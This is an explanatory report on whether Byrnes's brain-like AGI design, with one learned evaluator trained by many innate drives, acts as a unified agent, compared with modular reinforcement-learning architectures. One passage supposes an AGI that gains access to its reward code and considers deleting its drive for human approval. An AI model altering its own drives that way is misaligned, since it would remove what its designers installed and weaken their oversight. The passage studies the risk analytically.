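# Whether a single learned value function makes brain-like AGI a unified agent despite many innate drives

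## What is brain-like AGI, and what would it mean for it to be one agent?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and makes decisions by the same broad principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one, but Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has described how one might work in a book-length series of online posts. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says it could be sooner or later. He puts large language models in a different class of algorithm because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. This report's question applies to any machine with the design he describes, whether or not he is right about language models.

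People get hungry, avoid pain and want others to think well of them. Byrnes treats each of these as an innate drive, meaning a hardwired source of reward. In his model, all the drives help train one learned evaluator, which scores whatever plan comes to mind. When hunger favors one plan and the wish for approval favors another, the conflict may just reflect what the evaluator has learned about the two plans. Or the drives may still be competing with each other, with the evaluator only providing the place where they compete. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing how the system works and what "one agent" means.

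### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, which is hard because the reward for a good action may come much later.

Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return as the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

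G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts for about 0.86 now. Reward measures how good the present moment is, while the value function V(s) gives the return the agent can expect from situation s onward. An hour in the dentist's chair, for example, brings little reward but may still have high value.

The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and it cannot wait for the end of its life to check them. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, corrects each estimate with the next one:

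V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows s, and η sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the TD error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. These updates spread value backward from a reward to whatever reliably comes before it. For example, suppose a rat runs down a corridor, passes a doorway and finds food worth 10. All values start at zero, with η at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. On the first run, the doorway's value rises to 5, but the corridor's value stays at zero because the doorway was still worth nothing when the rat reached it. On the second run, the corridor's value rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25.

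Credit assignment is the step that determines which things gain or lose value after a surprise. It is simple for the rat but much more complicated for a person who falls ill after a dinner party and may come to dislike the fish, the restaurant or the host.

Many systems use two learners. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an actor selects actions, a critic estimates their value, and the actor learns from the critic's TD error. A model-based agent also learns how its environment behaves, so it can predict the likely results of an action before taking it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the classical methods, including TD learning, "the conceptual engine behind modern deep reinforcement learning".

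Textbooks assume that the reward is a single number. Some researchers defend this with the "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one such signal. Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Either way, the textbook agent gets its single objective from whoever wrote the reward function, whereas an animal has many drives that its brain has to turn into one decision.

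### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that they produce random, useless output early in life and become helpful only through experience. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), he calls the parts that do the Learning Subsystem. They make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, forms the Steering Subsystem, which contains routines fixed by evolution, such as goosebumps in the cold, alarm at the edge of a cliff, and reward for eating when underfed.

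The innate drives are the components of the reward function in the Steering Subsystem. Desires also depend on learning. The desire to get out of debt, for example, develops from innate drives together with a great deal of learned content about money, creditors and shame.

The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt, and the genome cannot wire a reaction to it, because which cortical neurons will represent it isn't fixed in advance. Byrnes uses the same reasoning to explain why a mouse's brainstem has a separate visual detector for dark shapes expanding overhead. The mouse needs to run from birds before its visual cortex has learned what a bird looks like. Yet learned concepts do set off innate reactions. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires, although no hardwired circuit could represent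 "colleague" or "scientist".

Byrnes's solution has several parts:

- The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, models the world and produces thoughts. A thought in his sense includes everything the person is perceiving, remembering and planning at that moment.
- The Thought Assessors are learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, that take the current thought as input. Each one predicts a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears.
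- The Steering Subsystem receives these predictions as a kind of scorecard. The entries mean the same thing in every brain, whatever that brain has learned, so fixed circuits can work with them.
- Valence is the resulting signal of how good or bad the thought is. If it is positive, the thought persists and can go on to move muscles. If it is negative, the thought drops out and the Thought Generator produces another.

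*Valence series: Introduction* (Byrnes, 2023) illustrates valence with a cold person who thinks of a sweater upstairs. The person doesn't enjoy climbing stairs but climbs them anyway, because the thought "I'm getting a sweater" includes the expected warmth. In reinforcement learning terms, the Thought Generator is both the actor and the model, and the critic is the Thought Assessor that guesses valence. Below, "the evaluator" always means this Thought Assessor.

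### One verdict from many predictors

As a first approximation, brain-like AGI has one value function that scores every plan, but that function supplies only a guess at a thought's valence. The Steering Subsystem produces the single final valence that determines whether the thought is kept or discarded. Its circuits also draw on the other Thought Assessors and on their own readings of pain, hunger and taste. They often pass the guess along unchanged, but they can also override it or settle on a value in between. Byrnes has himself described the design as having a multi-dimensional value function.

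Valence also doesn't fit the textbook definition of either reward or value. It resembles a reward when a stubbed toe lowers it, and a value when the prospect of candy raises it. Byrnes thinks the evaluator comes closer to predicting the next time the hardwired circuits will override its output than to estimating a discounted sum of all future rewards. As evidence, he says that a toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem to him twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. He also thinks the brain has other reinforcement learning systems with narrow jobs, such as fine muscle control. His claim about valence covers only the "main" system, which evaluates whether something is a good idea for the organism all things considered.

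Byrnes presents the full picture as his own view and says it is not the consensus in neuroscience. Even the claim that the cortex learns from scratch divides the field. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as broadly on his side. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, would reject the claim because they hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

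The philosopher Peter Carruthers writes in *On Valence* (2023) that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency, or shared scale, of intuitive decision-making in humans and other animals. This gives some support to the idea of a single verdict, but not to the particular wiring that Byrnes proposes. The evidence from animal brains needs to be considered separately.

An engineer who copied this design would not have to copy human drives. Byrnes expects the source code to have a "reward function slot" that programmers can fill as they like, for example with a drive to invent better solar cells. The AGI would have human-style social instincts only if someone worked out how they operate and chose to install them. Byrnes suspects that a young AGI would also need a drive for curiosity to learn much, although its makers could probably switch that drive off later. So even an AGI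 built for a single purpose would probably start with two drives, which could clash.

### Three meanings of "one agent"

People who disagree about whether such a mind is unified may simply have different things in view. At least three need separating.

The least demanding kind of unity is unity of control, which holds if one signal settles every choice. Byrnes's model has this almost by definition. He writes that the statement "We do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should feel nearly tautological, and that anyone who can think of a counterexample is using the word "valence" differently. He also calls valence a "final common pathway", a term neuroscientists apply to the motor neurons of the spinal cord. Every command to the skeletal muscles passes through those neurons, however many brain systems contributed to it. Unity of control therefore establishes little about the systems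 behind the signal, just as passing one budget doesn't show that a parliament has one party. Byrnes acknowledges that the calculation behind valence involves systems all over the brain.

Unity of ranking requires more. An agent has it if its desires form one consistent order. If it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it also prefers tea to water, and it keeps to that order however the options come to mind. A single evaluator doesn't guarantee this, because it ranks thoughts, and one course of action can be part of many different thoughts. *Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023) describes valence as a function that maps a thought to a real number, and gives the example of a trip to the gym. Someone who thinks of the trip as keeping a New Year's resolution finds it appealing, but the same person doesn't when thinking of a loud, cold, smelly room. Valence belongs to each thought rather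 than to the trip itself, so even with one evaluator, whether the agent prefers the gym to the sofa may depend on which thought comes up.

An agent is unified over time if its aims stay stable from month to month and survive its own reflection. Reflection involves higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish that cigarettes had no appeal, yet give in to the desire to smoke several times a day. The other kinds of unity don't guarantee stable aims. An agent's preferences could be consistent at any given time but change over the years as its evaluator keeps learning. Stable aims also don't require a single signal, since two business partners who never agree on details can follow the same charter for decades.

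The main alternative to Byrnes's design is a mind made of modules that compete for control of action, each with its own value function serving one drive. Such a mind clearly lacks a single evaluator, but it would not necessarily do worse on consistency or steadiness.

Much of this matters little in practice for humans, because nobody can remove a drive from their own hypothalamus. But a brain-like AGI would be software with a written reward function, and it might gain access to that code. In Byrnes's model, a plan to alter the Steering Subsystem is a thought like any other. The Thought Generator produces it, the Thought Assessors score it, and the hardwired circuits return a valence, which could be positive. Suppose an AGI has one drive for curiosity and another for human approval, and it considers deleting the second. If the drives were competing modules, the approval module would score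 its own removal badly and might have enough control over action to block it. With one evaluator, no separate module protects the approval drive. Whether the drive survives depends on how the thought of losing it scores, and that score could change with how the AGI frames the plan or what it has recently learned.

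## How does one evaluator settle a conflict between drives?

Suppose an agent with Byrnes's design comes home late, very hungry and very sleepy, and can't eat and sleep at the same time. In the mechanism Byrnes describes, neither drive proposes or defends a plan. The process is therefore less dramatic than his own example of these two drives, which he says will "duke it out" until one of them wins.

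### One decision, thought by thought

The Thought Generator first produces a thought, such as "I'm going to make a sandwich", which also includes the agent's hunger and heavy eyelids. The Thought Assessors score the thought, and the Steering Subsystem returns a valence of, say, +3. The thought stays, begins to steer the agent toward the kitchen, and calls up further thoughts about where the bread is.

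Then the agent thinks, "I'm going to bed." If that thought scores +4, it beats the plan it interrupted, and the agent turns toward the bedroom. If it scores +1, it fades and the sandwich comes back to mind. The agent is comparing two plans, and no part of it compares hunger with sleepiness directly. Each plan has one score that already reflects everything the evaluator has learned about food, rest and the agent's present state.

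A third plan, taking the sandwich to bed, might score +6 because it serves both drives. But it can win only if the Thought Generator generates it. Two agents with identical evaluators could therefore resolve the same conflict differently because one thought of a better plan.

One evaluator can weigh hunger against other drives only if hunger makes food more attractive. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says that an agent could learn from rewards alone that eating is good when hungry and bad when full. It would need more trial and error than an agent whose hardwired circuits adjust the value of eating to the state of its body.

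Byrnes thinks an agent has to compare whole plans one after another because each plan involves so much of the cortex. He describes the thought "I will go to the café" as a pattern of activity across practically the whole cortex. "I will go to the gym" is a different pattern in the same pools of neurons, so the two would garble each other if they occurred together. He compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple artificial neural network that stores memories as stable patterns of activity. It can store a dozen memories but recall only one at a time.

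Byrnes illustrates the process with an imaginary fish that is swimming left toward its cave when it passes the way to a reef where it often feeds. For a fraction of a second, the thought of turning right replaces the thought of turning left. If the new thought scores worse, the old one returns, and an observer might notice only a slight twitch to the right. Some evidence for this comes from rats. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, and Byrnes cites their measurements as showing that rats imagine the two routes in succession. The recordings support the claim about timing but don't show how many evaluators scored the routes. For humans, Byrnes relies mainly on introspection.

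Some competition does happen in parallel. Byrnes quotes Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* on the lamprey, a primitive fish whose brain has separate loops for tracking prey, fleeing predators and anchoring to a rock. The striatum blocks all of these behaviors by default and releases one when the signal for it becomes strong enough. Byrnes accepts this kind of competition as part of how a thought forms, and adds that weak activity in one small patch of cortex can spread over roughly a tenth of a second and displace the current thought. Fragments of plans therefore compete for a place in the next thought before the value function scores any whole plan. This doesn't make them modules, because a module would also need its own value function.

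### The agent and the demon

The scores are learned. Byrnes explains how by imagining a reinforcement learning system as two characters. One is DEDRA, a "desire-driven agent" who starts life with no desires. The other is a demon that can edit her desires. The demon can see the reward signal and how far DEDRA thinks her desires are being met. If she has 10 points of desire for something that turns out to bring a reward of −5, the demon edits her desires to shrink the gap.

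The demon doesn't understand the world, the reward function or the meaning of DEDRA's desires, so it follows rules of thumb. One rule is to change how desirable she finds whatever she is thinking about when the discrepancy appears. In brain-like AGI, her desires correspond to the evaluator, and the demon corresponds to the algorithm that trains the evaluator.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, August 2025) describes the same division without the demon. One algorithm learns how the world works and finds good plans, while a second, TD learning or something similar, updates desires based on reward. For example, learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala doesn't change what someone wants, but trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant gives them a new desire.

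The two kinds of learning can give different results. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly neutral. He infers that credit assignment responds strongly to first-hand experience and only weakly to hearsay. DEDRA also doesn't have to aim at reward when she plans. She uses her current desires, including any that the demon has got wrong.

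The demon's rule is easy to write down for a simple evaluator. Let each concept i have a feature xᵢ, equal to 1 if the concept is active in the current thought and 0 if it isn't. Each concept also has a weight wᵢ, and the evaluator's score is the sum of the weights of the active concepts:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

With V′ as the score of the following thought, the TD error is:

δ = r + γV′ − V

The demon then changes each weight in proportion to the error:

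wᵢ ← wᵢ + ηδxᵢ

An inactive concept has a feature of zero, so its weight doesn't change. The weights of all the active concepts change by the same amount, because the rule doesn't separate their contributions to the surprise.

If the episode ends with the reward, there is no following thought to score, so the error is r − V. That gives the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a 1972 model of animal learning. Braun (2020), in *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, describes it using the same components: events that are present or absent, a prediction that sums their weights, and weight changes proportional to the error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that the model resembles TD learning.

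A brain's evaluator would be far more complicated than a weighted sum. But with only one reward per episode, it makes no difference whether the evaluator predicts the next override, as Byrnes thinks, or a sum of rewards. The simplification also keeps the weights on concepts, which can stay active for a long time. If value had to spread backward one step at a time, as it did along the rat's corridor, and each step lasted 0.3 seconds, a person would need about ten million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that a concept such as "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite. A single good lunch can therefore make the bus ride attractive.

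### Cake, alone and in company

The agent now has two drives that conflict over cake. The sweetness of cake brings a reward of +5. Eating it in front of disapproving friends adds −8 from the approval drive, for a total of −3. The evaluator has two concepts, "cake" and "watched", whose weights both start at zero, and η is 0.5. The agent eats its first slice in front of these friends, then alternates between eating alone and eating with them.

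| Episode | Setting | Predicted | Reward | Error | Weight of "cake" | Weight of "watched" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watched | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | Alone | −1.50 | +5 | +6.50 | 1.75 | −1.50 |
| 3 | Watched | 0.25 | −3 | −3.25 | 0.13 | −3.13 |
| 4 | Alone | 0.13 | +5 | +4.88 | 2.56 | −3.13 |
| 5 | Watched | −0.56 | −3 | −2.44 | 1.34 | −4.34 |
| 6 | Alone | 1.34 | +5 | +3.66 | 3.17 | −4.34 |

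Each pair of episodes removes a quarter of the remaining error. The weights are 4.76 and −7.51 after 20 episodes and 4.99 and −7.97 after 40. They approach +5 and −8, the only values that predict both kinds of episode correctly. When the friends were there, the evaluator received only the total, −3, so it could separate the two contributions only because the agent sometimes ate alone.

In the first row, one bad experience has given "cake" a misleading weight of −1.5, although the cake itself was delicious. The sweetness drive contributed +5 to that episode, but the disapproval outweighed it. If the agent only ever ate cake in front of these friends, both weights would stay at −1.5, because together they predict −3 exactly and leave no error to learn from.

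The table also depends on the agent going on to eat cake alone. After the first episode, the thought of doing so scores −1.5, so an agent that followed its evaluator would drop the idea and never learn that the score was wrong. Something else, such as curiosity or a host who leaves cake out, has to lead it to the second episode. Otherwise, one unlucky dinner could settle the conflict between sweetness and approval for years, even when nobody is around to disapprove.

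Fully trained weights can also give wrong values. Suppose the agent has learned +5 for "cake" and −8 for "watched", and then visits friends who don't mind what it eats. The evaluator adds the two weights and gets −3, although eating would bring +5. Telling the agent that these friends are relaxed about food may not help much at first if credit assignment responds as weakly to hearsay as Byrnes thinks. The evaluator would even give −8 to sitting with friends and eating nothing, because the agent has only experienced "watched" together with "cake".

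If the agent does eat, the reward exceeds the prediction by 8, and the demon raises both active weights by 4. "Watched" rises to −4, which is an improvement, but "cake" rises to 9, which is too high. More dinners won't fix this while the evaluator has only two concepts. If half the agent's friends disapprove and half don't, eating in company brings an average reward of +1, and the weight of "watched" will hover around −4. The resulting prediction is too low for tolerant friends and too high for critical ones. The agent needs a third concept, "disapproving". After enough experience of eating alone, with tolerant friends and with critical friends, the weights for "cake", "watched" and "disapproving" approach 5, 0 and −8.

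Two agents with identical reward functions can act differently at the tolerant friends' table because they have learned different concepts. One has only the concept "watched", with its weight of −8, and turns the cake down. The other has learned the concept "disapproving" and takes a slice. An observer might wrongly conclude that the first agent has a stronger drive for approval, or that its approval drive won a struggle against its sweetness drive and the second agent's lost.

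This is the best case for treating a conflict between drives as a matter of credit assignment. After training, the evaluator represents the drives as weights on concepts, and the outcome depends on which concepts got the credit. The agent can have conflicting motivations about the cake without containing two separate minds.

The outcome depends on the reward function as well as credit assignment. Here the reward function subtracted 8 for disapproval and added 5 for sweetness. If it subtracted only 4 for disapproval, eating in front of the critics would bring +1, and a well-trained agent would eat the cake while they glared. So part of every conflict is settled before learning begins, when the drives are given their relative weights. Evolution sets these weights in an animal, and the programmers who write the reward function would set them in a brain-like AGI. Learning then determines what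 the agent expects to set off each drive.

### Which concept gets the credit?

As a first approximation, Byrnes says, the brain credits a reward to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. Someone who wins a prize may come to value hard work or a pair of lucky underwear, depending on which they were thinking about at the time. In Byrnes's view, the person doesn't choose between these, because credit assignment is "some dumb algorithm in the brain".

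Some of the results are less arbitrary than that rule suggests, because the brain's wiring limits which cues can get credit for which outcomes. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea. They don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sights and sounds.

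Timing matters too, because nausea tends to put an animal off whatever it tasted a few hours earlier, which is about how long bad food takes to make it ill. Byrnes cites work by Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) on neurons in the taste area of the cortex that stay marked for several hours after firing. The brain can then assign credit to those neurons even though the animal stopped thinking about its meal long ago. This is one reason why nausea is more likely to put someone off a food than off the people they ate it with.

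For other events the window is much shorter. If a stranger punches someone in the back while they are thinking about last night's television show, the victim's attention has to move to the punch before the update happens. Otherwise the victim will learn to expect back pain when thinking about the show. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly gets this order right.

Earlier learning also affects which signal gets the credit, an effect psychologists call blocking. After an animal learns that a light predicts food, the experimenter adds a tone that comes on with the light before the food arrives. The animal learns little about the tone, even though it is now just as reliable a signal. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh explain this with two assumptions of the Rescorla-Wagner model: predictions from all the stimuli present add up, and learning occurs only when events violate expectations.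 The light already predicts the food, so the food's arrival produces no prediction error from which to learn about the tone.

The first good predictor of a reward keeps the credit for it by default, though a better predictor can still displace it. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". In his example, a child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, the same person learns that certain neural signals predict those rewards equally well, but doesn't come to desire the signals, because "eating candy" already accounts for the rewards and leaves no prediction error to correct.

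Blocking makes the agent's mistake about its tolerant friends harder to avoid. Suppose everyone who has ever watched it eat cake has disapproved, and the weights have settled at +5 for "cake" and −8 for "watched". The agent then gets better at reading faces and learns the concept "disapproving". At the next dinner with the critics, "cake" and "watched" already predict the correct value of −3, so the error is zero and "disapproving" gets no weight. The agent can see that its friends disapprove, but its evaluator penalizes only their presence. Eating cake with tolerant friends would produce an error, but the agent has learned to avoid eating cake with anyone. If it had been able to read faces from the start, "watched" and "disapproving" would at least have shared the negative weight.

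So the order in which an agent has experiences and acquires concepts can affect how it resolves a conflict long afterward. The demon would eventually correct these errors if the agent met every kind of situation often enough and had the right concepts for all of them, but few agents will meet both conditions. The resulting desires may also be inconsistent, because the demon can't check its edits against one another.

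### The couch or the gym

A single evaluator has been assumed so far. Byrnes gave his simplest argument for a single scale when a reader asked him about separate value systems, each with its own reward signal. He replied that when he is deciding between sitting on the couch and going to the gym, his brain has to do one or the other, so it must somehow weigh the considerations against each other. He says a "singular reward signal" is one way to do that, and he hasn't heard of any other that makes sense to him.

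Byrnes extends the point to bacteria. A swimming bacterium moves in a straight line and now and then tumbles into a new random direction, tumbling less often when conditions are improving. He can't think of how it could use this method to both find food and avoid toxins without some overall measure of how things are going. He describes this as theoretical speculation and says he doesn't know much about bacteria.

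Byrnes argues that if each drive has diminishing returns, a single signal can lead an animal to eat for a while, then rest, then look for company, without separate drives taking turns. His example is a reward equal to log(eating) + log(social status). Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between the two, and each hour adds one unit. Using natural logarithms, nine hours of eating and one of socialising give a reward of about 2.2, while five hours of each give about 3.2, the highest possible.

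That answer works, but the couch-or-gym argument shows only that something has to arbitrate between the options, not that the brain learned a single evaluator to do it. Byrnes's own example of a bacterium arbitrates without a learned value function, since built-in chemistry combines its readings of food and toxins.

An animal could also have two learned evaluators, one trained on the rewards of exercise and the other on the rewards of rest, with a fixed rule that adds their scores or picks the higher one. It would still choose between exercising and resting. The phrase "singular reward signal" conflates the number used to train an evaluator with the number used to choose an action. Having to choose requires only the second.

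Byrnes allows that one could see the Thought Assessor that predicts food as an independent value system "of sorts", though he thinks that description is misleading in some ways. He also proposes that engineers give an AGI a separate value function for each drive, so that they can see which drive makes a plan attractive. Such an AGI would have several learned evaluators but would still make one choice at a time.

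Evidence that a brain has one evaluator has to concern what trains the evaluator, because observing that the brain reaches decisions isn't enough. When the agent eats cake in front of its disapproving friends, a single learner might receive the total of −3, or one learner might receive +5 for the cake while another receives −8 for the disapproval.

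## When does a contest between drives differ from one evaluator?

In the cake example, giving each drive its own learner would not change how the agent behaves. Suppose one learner receives only the sweetness reward and the other only the approval reward. Both follow the same update rule as before, with η at 0.5, and the agent acts on the sum of their scores. After the first slice in company, the sweetness learner gives "cake" and "watched" a weight of +2.5 each, while the approval learner gives each of them −4. The combined weight is −1.5 for each, the same as the single evaluator learned. The agent then eats a slice alone. The sweetness learner raises "cake" to 3.75. The approval learner had predicted −4 but no disapproval came, so it raises "cake" to −2. The combined weight for "cake" is now 1.75, which again matches the single evaluator.

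The totals keep matching because each correction is proportional to the reward minus the prediction. Correcting two parts and then adding them gives the same number as adding them first and then correcting the total. Someone who saw only what the agent chose to eat could not tell whether it had one learner or two, even after years of watching.

### Adding before learning or after

The same is true when rewards arrive much later. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be the priorities of the drives, so that the total reward is

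r = k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + …

If the agent sticks to one policy, the value of any situation under the total reward is

V(s) = k₁V₁(s) + k₂V₂(s) + …

Here V₁(s) is the return the agent can expect from the first drive's reward alone, V₂(s) the return from the second, and so on. A return is a sum of rewards, so adding them up by drive or by moment gives the same total. The equation holds for any policy, even a bad one, as long as every value on the right describes the same policy and uses the same discount factor.

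In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) trained one policy with a separate critic for each part of the reward. The policy learned from the weighted sum of the critics' outputs, and the researchers could see which reward was influencing the agent at each step. They report no loss in overall performance. Byrnes's proposal to give an AGI one value function per drive would work in much the same way, and wouldn't by itself split the AGI into competing agents.

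Additivity also limits what we can learn by fitting models to behavior. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) models people exploring an unfamiliar environment as two parallel learners, one for money and one for an internal reward such as novelty. The model combines the two learners' action values in a weighted sum. Novelty fitted people's choices better than the other internal rewards tested. That is evidence about what people find rewarding, but a single learner trained on both rewards might have fitted their choices just as well.

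Separate values have an advantage when priorities change. An agent that has just become very hungry can double the weight on its food values and act on the new total at once, whereas a single evaluator must already have learned what food is worth to a hungry agent. But the stored food values reflect the policy the agent followed while it was full, and a hungry agent will behave differently, so those values may be inaccurate.

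### Stay or go

Two learners behave differently from one when each learns as if it will choose every later action. Suppose an agent has one module for food and one for water, with equal priorities and no discounting. It can stay where it is and get 6 units of food and 6 of water, or go to a fork where it must choose between 10 units of food and 10 of water.

| Option | Food module | Water module | Sum |
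|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Go, if each module assumes it will choose the branch | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Go, if the agent in fact always takes the food branch | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go, if the agent in fact takes each branch half the time | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Going is worth 10 whatever the agent does at the fork, so it should stay. But the food module's value for going is based on turning toward the food, and the water module's is based on turning toward the water. Their sum is 20, which the agent could get only by taking both branches. In general, the sum of the best values for each drive is at least as high as the best combined value for all of them, and it is higher whenever the drives favor different later choices.

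The numbers are only an illustration. The analysis comes from Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who studied agents in which each module reports a value for every available action and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. They found that the outcome depends on the modules' learning rule. Both of the rules they compared estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s, and they differ in what they assume about the next action, a′:

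Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

When a module updates its value estimates, Q-learning (an off-policy rule) assumes the agent will next take the action that module rates highest, whereas Sarsa (an on-policy rule) uses the action the whole agent actually takes. Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa modules lead the agent to the best overall policy, while Q-learning modules can lead it to a worse one.

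More experience doesn't correct the Q-learning modules' error. Each time the agent goes to the fork and takes the food, the water module learns that the food branch has no water. But its value for going to the fork stays at 10, because the water branch is still there and the rule always uses the value of the best branch. Unlike the agent's mistakes about cake, which came from too little experience or too few concepts, this error can persist even with perfect knowledge of the fork.

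*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) gives a similar case with two juices. The true values of turning left and right are 3.5 and 4.5, but the values from Q-learning modules sum to 5 for each. The agent therefore picks left and right equally often, however strongly its choices follow its values.

Sarsa has a different weakness, which appears when priorities shift. Suppose the agent has been taking the food branch, so the water module's value for going is 0. Now the agent becomes thirsty and the weight on water triples. Staying is worth 6 + 18, or 24, while going and taking the water is worth 30. The Sarsa agent scores going at only 10, because its values still reflect taking the food branch. It therefore stays, although it would choose the water if it were already at the fork. An agent with Q-learning modules scores going at 40, which is too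 high, but it correctly goes and takes the water. In simulations where the favored juice kept changing, Mahajan and Seymour found that Sarsa modules partly unlearned the value of one juice while the agent pursued the other.

A single Sarsa learner would also have to relearn if thirst were not among its inputs. The value goes stale because the agent learns it under one policy and then switches to another, which can happen with any number of learners.

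Mahajan and Seymour propose a way around both problems. Their modules use "soft" Q-learning, which assumes that later choices will be somewhat random and penalises the agent for departing from a default way of behaving. The agent then combines the modules' values with a smoothed version of taking the largest:

Q = τ log(k₁e^(Q₁/τ) + k₂e^(Q₂/τ))

A small τ brings the result close to the larger of the two values. Mahajan and Seymour prove that the combination is exactly optimal, but only for a total reward that combines the drives by this same formula instead of adding them. With equal weights of one half and τ at 1, the formula turns the 6 and 6 from staying into 6, and the 10 and 0 from either branch into about 9.3. An agent with this objective is right to go, because the objective depends mostly on how well one drive is served and adds little for serving both. The modules agree with a single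 evaluator if it has the same objective.

### Other ways to settle the contest

Adding up values is only one arbitration rule. In W-learning, which the computer scientist Mark Humphrys proposed in the 1990s, the module with the highest bid picks the action. Each module's bid is roughly the value it would lose if another module's top-ranked action were taken. This rule doesn't help with the stay-or-go choice, because both modules rank going first. Their top-ranked actions don't conflict until the agent reaches the fork, when it is too late to stay.

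The two rules also treat compromises differently. Consider the agent that came home hungry and sleepy, and suppose that its three plans had the following scores:

| Plan | Hunger module | Sleep module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sandwich | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Go to bed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Take the sandwich to bed | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

If the agent picks the option with the highest total score across modules, it goes to bed with a sandwich. If the strongest bid wins instead, the agent goes to bed hungry, because the sleep module stands to lose 4 and the hunger module only 3. The sandwich in bed can't win under this rule because no module ranks it first. So an agent that keeps settling for one drive's favorite when a better compromise is available gives some evidence of a contest, though it may just have failed to think of the compromise.

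A compromise between drives can produce a bad action. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, imagines a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall. One module favors turning right and the other favors turning left. Going straight is second best for both, so it gets the highest total, and the robot hits the wall. The example is a little strange, since a module trained to avoid collisions ought to rank driving into a wall last. But it illustrates a real drawback of Tajmajer's method, which loses information about how much is at stake by rescaling every module's scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

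As a remedy, Tajmajer has each module also learn how much reward or punishment is close at hand and weight its vote accordingly. The collision module's vote counts for more near a wall, and the cleaning module's vote counts for more in the middle of a dirty carpet.

Any rule that uses the size of the modules' values needs those values to share a scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the rabbit that summed its modules' values settled at a lower overall score. In their alternative, an extra learner called the arbitrator ignores the size of the values and decides which module to follow in each situation. It learns from its own reward: 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step without food or wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf.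 Rescaling the wolf module's rewards didn't hurt this rabbit's performance. It learned to follow the wolf module when the wolf was near and the food module otherwise.

Simpkins and Isbell also cite a proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas that no arbitration rule is ideal. It adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. With three or more actions to choose from, no rule can do all of the following:

- handle any set of modules
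- pick an action that every module prefers
- compare two actions without regard to a third
- ignore changes in a module's scale
- keep any one module from always getting its way

Their own design gives up the last of these and treats the arbitrator as a benevolent dictator. With innate drives, it is easier to give up the fourth instead, because evolution or a programmer can set all the drives' rewards on a common scale.

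Either way, something compares the drives on a single scale. In the rabbit with an arbitrator, a learned value function trained on one reward does this. It closely resembles Byrnes's evaluator, except that it chooses among modules instead of plans. The modules still matter because the arbitrator can pick only from the actions they propose. But the arbitrator's reward is the best guide to what the rabbit as a whole is trying to achieve.

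### Turning several needs into one reward

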